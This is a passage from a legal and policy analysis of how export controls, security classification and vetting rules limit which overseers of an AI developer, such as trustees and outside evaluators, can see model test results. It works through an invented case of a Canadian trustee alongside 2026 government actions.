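The Harvard Law Review essay suggests Commerce might respond that access could gradually give away what the rule protects, because a rival who asks a model enough questions can use the answers to train a copy, a practice called distillation. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access a release. A skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, yet BIS doesn't count giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because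 BIS has expressly excluded object code but not AI models.

Another theory, which the essay credits to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, matters more to overseers. Under this theory, a single answer from a model might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. That would avoid the argument about weights, since the user plainly receives the answer. It doesn't justify the June directive, because Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make. But the theory could apply to a transcript, which is a collection of a model's answers, even if BIS never again claims that access alone is an export.

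The government defended its decision mostly on other grounds. Kessler told a House committee in July that the directive rested on an official evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's own testing body, carries out such assessments. He also said that an is-informed letter needs no formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. His testimony bears on whether the government had a reason to worry and followed its own procedures, but not on whether Congress gave Commerce power over remote access.

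A court might have answered that question. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington to cancel the directive and stop its enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects from control.

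*Legion LegalTech v. United States* appears not to have settled whether remote access is an export. A week after Legion sued, Commerce withdrew the directive that Legion wanted the court to cancel, and there is no reported ruling on the question. The advisory opinions still favour companies that give foreign overseers remote access, but BIS has shown that it may take a different view when it thinks a model is dangerous enough.

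Anthropic's experience also shows that a legally doubtful order can be as effective as a sound one for a few weeks. The company disagreed with the directive but obeyed it within hours. An overseer who had to reach a decision in those two weeks would have lost access to the model, even if a court had later found the order unlawful.

### A foreign trustee under the June exemption

If the Canadian trustee in the invented case had served at Anthropic in June 2026 and wanted to try Mythos 5, the letter of June 12 would have required a licence, even for someone in the United States with a passport from a friendly country.

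The June 26 exemption would probably not have covered the trustee either. The trustee was not a listed organisation, did not work for one, and was not an Anthropic employee, because members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are outsiders by design. A lawyer might have argued that "employees" should include a trustee because power over the company's board makes the role part of its management, but relying on that argument would have been risky because the letter carried penalties. A trustee who worked for a listed organisation might have qualified, although access through an employer is an odd basis for overseeing Anthropic.

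Perversely, the letter would have let a Canadian engineer at Anthropic use Mythos 5 again from June 26 but not a Canadian trustee who helped choose the company's directors. Lutnick was probably trying to restore access for people who needed the model for their work, and may never have considered trustees. The letter would also have excluded a foreign evaluator from an organisation such as METR, if that organisation was not on the list. The gap stopped mattering four days later, but officials may well use this letter as the starting point for the next one.

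However, the trustee would have kept access to much of the evidence, because Lutnick's letters controlled the two models, not documents about them. On an ordinary reading, Anthropic could still have shown the trustee its verdict, its scores and any transcripts that contained no controlled technology. A company that responded to a similar letter by cutting a foreign trustee off from all information about a model would be going further than the letter required.

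Anthropic could have protected its overseers by asking for the exemption to cover them too. Lutnick had already agreed that the company's foreign employees were an acceptable risk, and adding five trustees or a named group of evaluators would have been a small further request. Developers can raise the issue before the next emergency. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a rule controlling models with specified capabilities under 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list. A published rule would give overseers notice and could include an exception for them.

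### The dispute over UK access to new models

The UK AI Security Institute is both an outside overseer and part of a foreign government. According to Anthropic, it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. The June directive then required a US licence for the institute to access the released model, as it did for everyone else outside the United States. The June 26 exemption went to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

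In September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold new models back from the institute until US testers had examined them. It reportedly reversed the request in October.

A request of this kind is not an export control. Ignoring it would not in itself have broken any export rule, so a developer that followed it would have been choosing to withhold access. It would have been accurate for that developer to tell the institute "The White House has asked us not to show you this, and we have agreed", but not "We can't show you this." The institute could have argued with the decision or asked the British government to raise it in Washington.

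The June directive limited how freely companies could choose, because it had shown what might follow a refusal. An executive order of June 2, 2026 had set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the US government up to 30 days with a model before release. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that expects a request to become a licence requirement may treat the request as mandatory.

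A reasonable argument for letting US testers go first is that the US government may want to know about an American model's dangerous abilities before any other government does, even a close ally's. But if the first tester is slow and the release date doesn't move, later testers can be left with no time to test before release. Evaluators often get only days with a model, so waiting for the US tests could have used up all of the institute's time. That would also have left the public with one government's judgement instead of the two it had before. The institute has since published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, so the September request did not shut it out permanently.

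The existing rules would have given the White House little basis for a legal ban on sending weights to London, if it had wanted one. Even if BIS had enforced entry 4E091, it would have presumed approval for the United Kingdom. The cybersecurity exception denies controlled tools to some governments' agencies, but not to the United Kingdom's. The White House would have needed a new rule or another letter.

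### The Canadian trustee and the six items

The invented company now has to decide what its Canadian trustee may see. In this example, it has received no is-informed letter about this model, and the government still isn't enforcing 4E091.

Export law allows the trustee to read the verdict and the scores, because they describe how well the model performed and contain no instructions for making or using a controlled item. The company may have other good reasons to keep them confidential.

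Most of the test method is also safe to show, because an outline of the tests, the marking scheme and the conditions in which the model ran would rarely count as controlled technology. The questions need checking, because one that asks the model to correct a detailed procedure for producing a listed toxin could itself contain what the regulations control. The company can remove that question, tell the trustee it has done so, and show the rest.

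The transcripts need close review. A biologist and an export lawyer would have to read them together to check whether any passage contains information needed to produce a listed pathogen or toxin. They can set aside passages that only repeat published science. If the model has combined scattered facts into a working procedure, or corrected an error in the literature, the result may be new enough to fall outside the exclusion for published science. Showing such a passage to this trustee, whether on a screen or on paper, would be an export to Canada and could need a licence.

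That justifies removing some pages for one trustee, but not withholding the transcripts from all five. The four Americans can read the full set in the United States. While the company applies for a licence, the Canadian can read the other pages and a biologist's summary that leaves out the controlled details. If the company says every page is off limits, the trustee can ask which entry on the control list applies and who classified the pages.

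The cybersecurity exception would probably allow the company to show the Canadian the unpatched flaw, so the company can't cite export law as its reason for refusing. It should still refuse to show the flaw to the Canadian or the four Americans, because none of them needs the flaw's location to judge a biological threshold.

Export officials have tried hardest to control the weights, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to them is probably a release of technology. But while 4E091 is dormant and no letter is in force, the company might be able to give this trustee a copy without a licence, although doing so would still be reckless. If the trustee wants to ask the model new questions, the company can offer supervised access on its own systems, which is not an export under the older BIS opinions.

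## Classified test results and overseers without a clearance

Under export law, the four American trustees in the invented case could read the whole file, but classification can keep all five trustees from seeing it. In the United States, a person may see classified information only if the government has granted them a security clearance, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and their work requires that particular information. A seat on a company's board or trust does not replace any of these requirements, and the company can't waive them.

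Suppose a government agency has also tested the invented model, using classified material on biological weapons, and has sent the company a classified report. The trustees have to rule on the same danger without being allowed to read that report.

### How a finding becomes classified

Most classified information gets that status under Executive Order 13526. The order lets officials classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, if they can reasonably expect its release to damage national security. The levels, from lowest to highest, are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret.

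A developer's own test results do not become classified merely because they are alarming. Results usually become classified because they contain government secrets. If an agency bases its questions on secret intelligence about a weapons programme, any transcript that repeats the questions has the same classification. A list of the model's correct answers may also be classified, because it would show where the model matched the intelligence. The developer can still show its trustees a separate test that its own staff ran with public sources.

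A different law, the Atomic Energy Act, covers information about nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines "Restricted Data" as all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material such as plutonium, or using that material to produce energy, except data that officials have removed from the category. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data, so a model that worked out part of a bomb design from physics textbooks could generate Restricted Data on a private company's computers.

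The Energy Department presumes that new information of this kind is Restricted Data until its director of classification decides. But when a private party generated the information without a government contract, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify it, and only in writing. The department must then announce the decision publicly but need not give details. A developer whose test produces a plausible weapon design therefore can't be sure whether the design is classified until the department rules on it. The sensible course is to lock the transcript away and ask the department for a decision.

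Before classifying information, officials must consider whether it would help terrorists, whether knowledgeable people already know it, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. They may not classify it if they significantly doubt the need to, or in order to hide a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Any member of the public, including a trustee without a clearance, can propose that the department declassify something, but the answer may come long after the release decision.

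People with access to Restricted Data are not allowed to confirm suspected secrets in published sources, because doing so would reveal which claims are true. A marked transcript of a model's answers raises the same concern, because the marks show which answers are correct. The marks that a trustee needs to judge a test of the model's nuclear knowledge can therefore be more sensitive than the answers.

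### What the nuclear agency told Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its experts tried to get the model to give out dangerous nuclear information. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in one, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

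After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish a conversation about developing a nuclear weapon from one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that flags worrying conversations with Claude.

The NNSA could not share everything it knew about weapons, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled these prompts correctly. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

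Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2% of the time overall. About 73% of the prompts must have been harmful, because all the errors were missed harmful prompts (3.8% ÷ 5.2% = 0.73). In a set of 300, only about 80 prompts would have been harmless, which is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3%. In real use, where almost every conversation is harmless, even that rate would produce far more false alarms than correct ones. After deploying the classifier, Anthropic did find false alarms, including some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second step that reviewed flagged conversations together identified these as harmless.

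A trustee without a clearance can do the same arithmetic and ask the same questions about the classifier, and so can judge how well the safeguard works. But the trustee can't judge how dangerous the model would be without it, because Anthropic published no figure for how much Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. In its account, Anthropic mentions receiving the indicators and feedback on the classifier, but no test scores.

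### Cyber tests under the June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order behind the voluntary early-access arrangement, also calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

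Under the order, officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company that volunteers its model has no guarantee of learning why the NSA reached its decision. The order doesn't mention the company's directors or trustees.

Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for this cooperation. They met the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

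Some details of the framework have come out. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that it does not restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download, once a developer has released them. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes a description of the covered models as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That description is broader than the order, which bases the designation on cyber capabilities. The think tank also argues that the June export controls on Anthropic in effect turned the voluntary arrangement into licensing.

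Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the framework, but the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. By mid-September the government had released 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In mid-October the public still did not know who had access to the framework, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

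The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the framework to be classified. An unpublished document may be confidential without being classified. If the framework is unclassified, a company that has a copy may be free to show it to its trustees unless it has promised not to. A trustee who hears "We can't show you the framework" should ask whether the document has a classification marking. If it doesn't, the company can ask the White House for permission to share it.

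The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, leaving no outside expert to catch its mistakes. A developer's trustees can't fill that gap without seeing the benchmark, but they can get other evidence about cyber capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute published its main findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, and a developer can run its own attacks on practice networks without using government secrets. Private testing is harder for nuclear weapons, because a realistic test might itself produce Restricted Data.

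### Which senior people need a clearance

A company that needs classified information to work for the US government must join the National Industrial Security Program and follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). The company itself needs approval, usually called a facility clearance, before its employees can see classified material under the programme.

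A developer can't apply for a facility clearance itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the access must meet a legitimate government need. A developer that wanted a clearance only so that its trustees could read a report would have to persuade an agency that the government needed them to read it.

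The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires the company's senior management official, its facility security officer, and the official in charge of detecting insider threats to hold clearances at all times. One employee may fill more than one of these roles. The senior management official is accountable for the whole operation, can't delegate that accountability, and must stay fully informed about the classified work. At least one senior manager will therefore know about it even if no outside director does.

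The company must also list any other official who owns a majority interest or has direct or indirect authority to influence its management. The list would usually include directors, and probably trustees who can replace most of the board. The government agency that supervises the company's security can require each person on the list to get a clearance, or let the company exclude them from access to classified information.

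To exclude someone, the board passes a formal resolution, worded as the rule prescribes, and sends the agency a copy. The board must affirm that the person "will not require, will not have, and can be effectively and formally excluded from" all classified information disclosed to the company. It must also affirm that the person's position would not enable them to adversely affect the company's policies or practices in performing classified contracts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar procedure for the companies it oversees, in *§ 95.18 Key personnel*.

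The hypothetical company would struggle to sign this resolution for its trustees. If its classified work were a small contract unrelated to model releases, the board might truthfully affirm that the trustees didn't need the information. But if the work includes testing the model that the trustees must rule on, they do need it. The board would also have to explain why trustees with power over a major release could not affect the classified work.

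The resolution covers only classified information, so the company can't use it to keep excluded trustees from ordinary test results or other unclassified records. Each year the senior management official must certify that the other listed leaders have been briefed on the company's inspection of its own security programme. If a change at the company means a leader now needs a clearance, the board can temporarily exclude that person while the government decides, provided a cleared employee can take over the person's security duties.

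### Cleared outside directors at foreign-owned companies

Some company boards already include cleared outsiders under the programme. A foreign owner might use its power over a US contractor to obtain secrets or disrupt classified work, so the government requires the company to limit that power. If the foreign investor is entitled to a board seat but doesn't control the company, at least one outside director must be a cleared US citizen. If the investor does control the company, it may either keep a minority of the board seats under a special security agreement or hand its votes to cleared US citizens, who join the board and exercise nearly all the powers of ownership.

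These outside directors, trustees and proxy holders must live in the United States and have had no earlier involvement with the company or its foreign owner. They and any company officers on the board who hold clearances form a permanent government security committee. The committee makes sure the company protects its classified information, investigates violations and reports them to the authorities. The facility security officer advises the committee, and management can't appoint or replace that officer unless the committee's chair agrees.

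When Verstein (2018) studied arrangements of this kind in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, about 400 companies had them, including the American operations of Rolls-Royce, BAE and Siemens. AI developers could borrow two features: the government is willing to clear directors who do not work in management, and a small committee can handle secrets that the rest of the board never sees.

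But the committee's job is to stop secrets from leaking, not to assess whether the company's product is safe. *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, from the government's security agency, DCSA, tells these directors to act in the company's best interests, consistent with US national security. A committee at an AI developer could fully meet its duties by keeping a frightening test result secret, and would have no duty under the programme to ask whether the company should release the model.

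The two arrangements also keep different people out. The government tries to keep secrets at a foreign-owned contractor from an owner it doesn't fully trust, while classification at an AI developer can keep evidence from the people whose job is to check management. Copying the committee without changing its duties would formalise the overseers' exclusion.

A clearance also does not make someone competent to judge a model. Verstein finds that many of the cleared directors are former spies, military officers and law enforcement officials, some with little business experience. He describes an extreme case from the Second World War, when the US government seized General Dyestuff, a German-linked chemical company, and removed its president, Ernst Halbach, as a front for the enemy. The new managers knew so little about the business that the government brought Halbach back as a consultant, and he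 was soon running the company again. Similarly, an AI developer that filled its committee with retired officers could find that they knew too little virology to judge its models.

### Clearing some of the trustees

Without access to the agency's report, the hypothetical trustees might learn only that it exists and perhaps that management finds it reassuring. A director's general right to see company records doesn't override classification. The trustees are still responsible for the decision, and if the model later helps someone make a weapon, they can't excuse that decision by citing a report they never read.

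One option is to give two or three trustees security clearances. They could then read the report, question the agency's testers and vote based on what they learned. The company may not need a facility clearance for this, because the programme's rules leave agencies free to give individuals access directly under other authorities. The agency would have to agree that the trustees needed the information, and the government would have to investigate their backgrounds. Both steps could take longer than the time left before release.

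The Canadian trustee would probably be left out. The US government ordinarily grants clearances only to US citizens, with narrow exceptions that allow some non-citizens limited access. Replacing that trustee with an American would solve the legal problem, but it would also make access to secrets a condition of serving as an overseer, and a trust might lose its best biologist as a result.

Giving security clearances to only a minority of trustees also divides the trust. Suppose two cleared trustees vote against releasing a model and the other three ask why. The two can say that they read the report, but they can't give their classified reasons. The others must defer to them or outvote them without understanding the objection. The cleared trustees depend on an agency that can withdraw their access, which may make them reluctant to criticise its testing.

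This answer suits a developer whose models the government tests regularly, because the trustees can get their clearances before they need them. It works best if at least one cleared trustee has the scientific knowledge to question the result.

### An unclassified summary from the agency

The agency could instead write a summary that all five trustees can read. The NNSA's indicator list is a useful precedent, because the agency turned what it had learned in a classified setting into something that a private company could use. A trustee would need different information:

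- which version of the model the agency tested, and whether its safeguards were on
- what kind of harm the test concerned
- whether the result supports or undermines the company's verdict, and how confident the testers are
- what further protections the agency recommends

A summary like this treats the Canadian and American trustees equally and lets them discuss the result together. It also means they don't have to rely on management's account. A company that can choose when to mention classified results can share the reassuring ones and withhold the rest. The trustees can reduce that risk by asking the agency to send its summary straight to them after every test, whatever the outcome.

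But the trustees can't check the summary against the evidence, so any mistake the testers missed will remain in it. An agency may also leave out details that embarrass it, or write so cautiously that the trustees learn nothing useful. Sometimes even the conclusion reveals too much. For example, saying that the model solved a particular problem could confirm that a secret solution exists. The agency might then be able to say only that it advises against release.

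As with the company's own tests, a summary may be enough unless the result is close to the threshold. If it is close or conflicts with the unclassified tests, the trustees need someone to examine the evidence for them.

### A cleared delegate

The trustees could send a scientist who already holds a clearance, such as a retired weapons-laboratory biologist. The scientist would read the full report, question the testers and give the trustees a conclusion. Before the trustees received it, the agency would check that its wording revealed nothing classified.

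The trustees should write their questions before the delegate reads anything. They could ask whether the testers switched off the safeguards, whether any result would put the model over the threshold, and whether the delegate would approve the release on this evidence. The delegate should be allowed to answer "I can't tell." The agency can clear short answers more easily than a long explanation, and fixed questions make it harder for anyone to steer the delegate away from an awkward subject.

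It also matters who employs the delegate. Under the industrial security rules, a consultant to a cleared contractor counts as the contractor's employee for security purposes. A delegate whom the developer hired and paid as a consultant would not look very independent. The trustees could instead choose the person themselves and ask the agency to grant access directly.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors of the standards for testing frontier models. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Those restrictions probably also mean that a trust could not hire a centre directly and the government would have to arrange the review. A centre that relies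 on Defense Department funding is also better placed to catch a developer's mistakes than to challenge the NSA.

Using a delegate is probably the best of the three answers for a difficult one-off decision, although the trustees still can't inspect the delegate's reasoning. They can choose someone with the right expertise, and the Canadian trustee receives the same conclusion as everyone else. For a developer that faces classified tests several times a year, getting trustees cleared would be worth the extra effort, with a summary for those who remain uncleared.

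If the agency refuses all three, the trustees can ask the company for more unclassified testing, or withhold approval and record that they could not examine the government's report. They could also approve the release if the other evidence is strong enough by itself. They should give little weight to management's assurance that the secret report is favourable, because they cannot check it.

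## Vetting overseers and screening them for conflicts of interest

A retired weapons biologist with a security clearance could read a classified report on the trustees' behalf. If the biologist also owned shares in the developer, the trustees would have good reason to doubt the biologist's verdict. They could not learn of this conflict from the clearance, which shows that the government trusts the biologist with secrets but not that the biologist will judge a company fairly.

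An overseer needs three qualities that people often confuse. The overseer should be discreet, independent (with nothing to gain from a verdict that suits the company), and free of loyalty to any rival or foreign power that might want the material.

A person can have one of these qualities and lack another. The developer's former head of security may be discreet but is hardly independent while holding the company's stock. An engineer at a rival laboratory may have no stake in the developer and no history of leaks, but works for a firm that would profit from the developer's confidential information. A reporter may own no shares and have no foreign ties, but has a job that involves publishing secrets. A Canadian virologist could have all three qualities and still need an export licence to read some of the material.

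### How the government decides whom to trust

US agencies use the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) to decide who may hold a security clearance. The guidelines' thirteen headings include allegiance, foreign influence, debt, drug use and the handling of protected information. Officials weigh favourable and unfavourable information together, including how serious and how recent any misconduct was. A single problem can still justify a refusal, and officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

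Contact with a relative abroad counts against an applicant for a security clearance if it makes it more likely that someone could pressure or manipulate the applicant. Officials consider which country the relative lives in and what the relative does there. Dual citizenship alone doesn't disqualify a US citizen. Officials worry about unpaid debts because a desperate person may do something illegal for money, and about unexplained wealth because it may come from spying. Debts that follow a job loss or a medical emergency matter less if the applicant dealt with them responsibly. An applicant who refuses to answer investigators truthfully will normally not get a clearance.

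These criteria cover discretion and foreign loyalties but were not designed to measure independence from a company. An applicant with $10 million in an AI developer's shares could satisfy the financial guideline, since wealth from a legal source is not a concern.

A private company has no access to intelligence files, but it can call candidates' referees, search public records and sanctions lists, and ask candidates to disclose their employers, investments and foreign ties. The evaluator METR runs background and reference checks when it hires, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). It also trains each new employee individually, using mock questioning to practise deflecting sensitive questions.

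California, where most leading AI developers are based, restricts employers' use of outside investigators. An employer that commissions an investigative report on a candidate must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. The rules apply to checks "for employment purposes", so they may not cover an unpaid trustee, but a cautious company would follow them anyway.

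### Khawam and Schnabel's proposal

In July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel proposed a graded vetting system in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. They offered it as an alternative to shutting foreign staff out of the most advanced models, which the government's June directive to Anthropic had briefly done. They cite an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

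They would match the depth of the check to the harm that a person's access could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists.
- People who query unreleased models or run biological and cyber tests would also face questions about their contacts with certain countries, such as regular travel, business interests or continuing ties to officials.
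- The few who could move model weights or switch off safeguards would answer a detailed questionnaire based on the government's clearance criteria, and the checks would continue while they held the role.

The vetting would be part of a technology control plan, a written procedure that companies in other industries already use to decide who may see export-controlled material. Khawam and Schnabel add that AI developers should log what people ask a model and what it answers, because a model can produce controlled information that no stored file contained. They accept that a laboratory may have to keep employees who are Chinese nationals out of some weapons tests, though not away from its models altogether, because US policy under the rules on military technology is to refuse licences for them.

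The proposal is about employees, but it extends easily to overseers. In the invented case, a trustee who reads only the verdict and the scores would need the basic check. A trustee who reads the transcripts sees much the same content as someone running the tests, which would justify questions about foreign contacts. No trustee needs the weights, so none should have to undergo the most intrusive vetting. A company that demanded it of all five would be vetting them for their seniority rather than for the material they can reach.

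### What discrimination law allows

Some companies respond to export rules by hiring only Americans, which can be illegal. The Immigration and Nationality Act, reproduced in the Justice Department's *Unfair Immigration-Related Employment Practices* (2007), bars employers with more than three employees from using citizenship status as a reason to reject or fire US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. An employer may insist on citizenship if a law, regulation or government contract requires it, and may prefer a citizen to an equally qualified non-citizen.

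U.S. export controls contain no hiring requirements and treat permanent residents and refugees like citizens, according to the Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024). After the Justice Department concluded that General Motors had discriminated against non-citizens, the company agreed to stop requiring permanent residents to show foreign passports as a condition of employment and to separate its export-control checks from its work authorization checks.

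Unpaid trustees have much less protection. The Act covers hiring "for employment", and a trustee who takes no salary and answers to no manager is not ordinarily an employee. Even as an employee, the hypothetical Canadian trustee could not bring a citizenship discrimination claim under the Act, because its protected group excludes people on work visas.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin, including citizenship rules that have that purpose or effect. It too protects employees. The EEOC's *Threshold Issues*, guidance from the federal agency that enforces Title VII, advises that volunteers and board members are usually not covered. A volunteer may be covered if the role brings substantial benefits, such as a pension, or regularly leads to a paid job. One of Anthropic's trustees left for a job at the company in August 2026, but one move hardly shows that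 the role regularly leads to employment. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) notes that Title VII has an exception for jobs with national security requirements.

Title VII doesn't cover independent contractors either, but the EEOC judges who is one mainly by who controls how the work is done, not by the label in the contract. Some METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment, which suggests that Anthropic employs them. If METR directs their investigation, that is stronger evidence that Anthropic doesn't. Either way, they are METR's employees, so METR could not adopt an Americans-only rule just because a developer preferred it.

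A contractor's best claim may come from Section 1981, a civil rights law dating from 1866 that gives everyone in the country the same right to "make and enforce contracts". In *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a naturalised American said that Meta had refused to hire him because it preferred visa holders it could pay less. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allowed the case to proceed. Courthouse News reported that the magistrate judge who had dismissed the case accepted that the law protects non-citizens, and the appeal extended the protection to citizens. An evaluator that lost a contract because of its owner's nationality could try the same argument. So could a trustee with a written agreement, though an unpaid seat on a trust is very different from a job at Meta. The ruling conflicts with an older Fifth Circuit decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Must Face US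 Citizenship Bias Case, Ninth Circuit Says* (2024).

A developer could therefore probably reserve unpaid trust seats for US citizens, with some risk of a lawsuit, but it could not truthfully say that export law required this. The restriction would also be a poor choice, because nationality is a weak predictor of whether a particular person will leak, and suspicion based on ancestry has a bad record. According to Marine Corps Times, the first Trump administration's "China Initiative" charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud, and nearly all the charges were later dropped.

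### Conflict-of-interest rules in practice

Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are not allowed to have a financial stake in the company, which removes the most obvious reason to favour a profitable release. The rule doesn't cover future jobs, as a trustee's move to the company in August 2026 showed. A trustee who hopes to work for the company still has a reason to please it. A waiting period between leaving the Trust and joining the company would reduce that incentive.

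Richard Fontaine's appointment raises a different problem, because his experience is useful but is not evidence of independence. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. He also spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Anthropic rightly presented this experience as useful for decisions about AI and global security. Someone who has handled government secrets is also more likely to know how to handle a company's.

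Long government service could also affect how a trustee sees a dispute between the developer and the US government, such as the one in June 2026. It might make the trustee too ready to accept official secrecy, or better at recognising a weak case for it. Nothing suggests that Fontaine has favoured either side. A rule about shares doesn't cover this kind of loyalty, so trustees should disclose their other posts and their employers' major donors as well as their investments.

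Two private evaluators have published conflict policies, and they disagree about whether developers should pay. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free model access from developers. It promises to disclose in the relevant report any conflict it can't remove. METR is well funded without the companies' money, and its *Updates* put new commitments at about $71 million over six months in 2026.

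Apollo Research generally asks developers to pay the market rate for its work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses payment that depends on the result, accepts no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and takes staff with a financial interest off the evaluation. These rules stop a developer from paying for a particular result, but a paid evaluator may still want the next contract. METR avoids that pressure but still needs developers to give it access, and neither organization's policy can protect it if a developer stops inviting it.

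### Whether vetting reduces leaks

There is little public evidence on how well vetting prevents leaks. The Security Executive Agent states that dishonesty during vetting "may be predictive" of how someone will protect secrets, but gives no figures. Khawam and Schnabel rely on decades of practice in other industries, not on a comparison of leaks with and without vetting. Edward Snowden had a clearance when he took documents from the NSA, so vetting misses some people, but nobody can count the leaks it prevented by keeping others out.

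When leakers are rare, even a good check flags mostly honest people. As an invented example, suppose that 10 in every 10,000 candidates would deliberately leak, and that the check catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the honest candidates. It would flag 8 leakers and about 500 honest people, so fewer than 2% of those flagged would be real threats. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask more questions, but not to exclude someone automatically.

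Vetting also does little to prevent other kinds of leak. Outside attackers stole METR's access key in 2026. Honest people make mistakes too, and METR warns its staff about calendar entries visible on meeting-room screens, rooms with thin walls, and betting on forecasting sites about things they know from work. It gives unreleased models codenames such as "playful-panda" and keeps a log of slips and near-misses. If evaluators published totals from such logs, developers could better judge whether to focus on background checks or training.

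### When a company vets its critics

Suppose the invented trust wants to fill a vacancy with a biologist who has criticised the developer in newspapers and has a brother in Shanghai. The company's security team runs a check and reports an "unacceptable risk" without giving details. The trustees can't tell whether the team based its finding on the brother or the criticism.

The main objection to letting a company vet its own overseers is that it could easily use security decisions to exclude critics, since these decisions depend on judgement and often come without reasons. Copying the government's criteria uncritically could make this worse, because they count the unauthorised release of an employer's information against an applicant. Someone who exposed a real danger at a previous job could then look like a careless leaker. And if a company resolves every doubt in favour of security, it can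 reject anyone it can raise a doubt about.

A company that chooses its own evaluators can pass over difficult ones without having to reject them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments that member companies carry out "where appropriate", which leaves developers to decide when they need one. Anthropic's Trust is better protected because existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with" the company. But if the company could refuse to clear a new trustee to read the files, that trustee would be a much less effective overseer.

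An outside vetting body would help if the company couldn't pick or dismiss it. The trustees could appoint the body, and the company could pay it a fixed fee and receive only its decision, not the candidate's private details. The government could do the checks instead. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers AI companies help with vetting, and Khawam and Schnabel suggest that agencies could keep sensitive intelligence to themselves and send companies only a recommendation. That is reasonable for an engineer, but for an overseer it would replace the company's unexplained veto with the government's, and an overseer may need to criticise the government's testing too. Someone independent of both the company and the government should at least see the reasons for the recommendation.

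Published criteria make abuse of vetting easier to spot, especially if they state that public criticism is not a ground for refusal. They can't prevent it, because any usable list includes vague terms like "judgement" and "reliability". Candidates therefore also need to know the case against them and have a chance to answer it.

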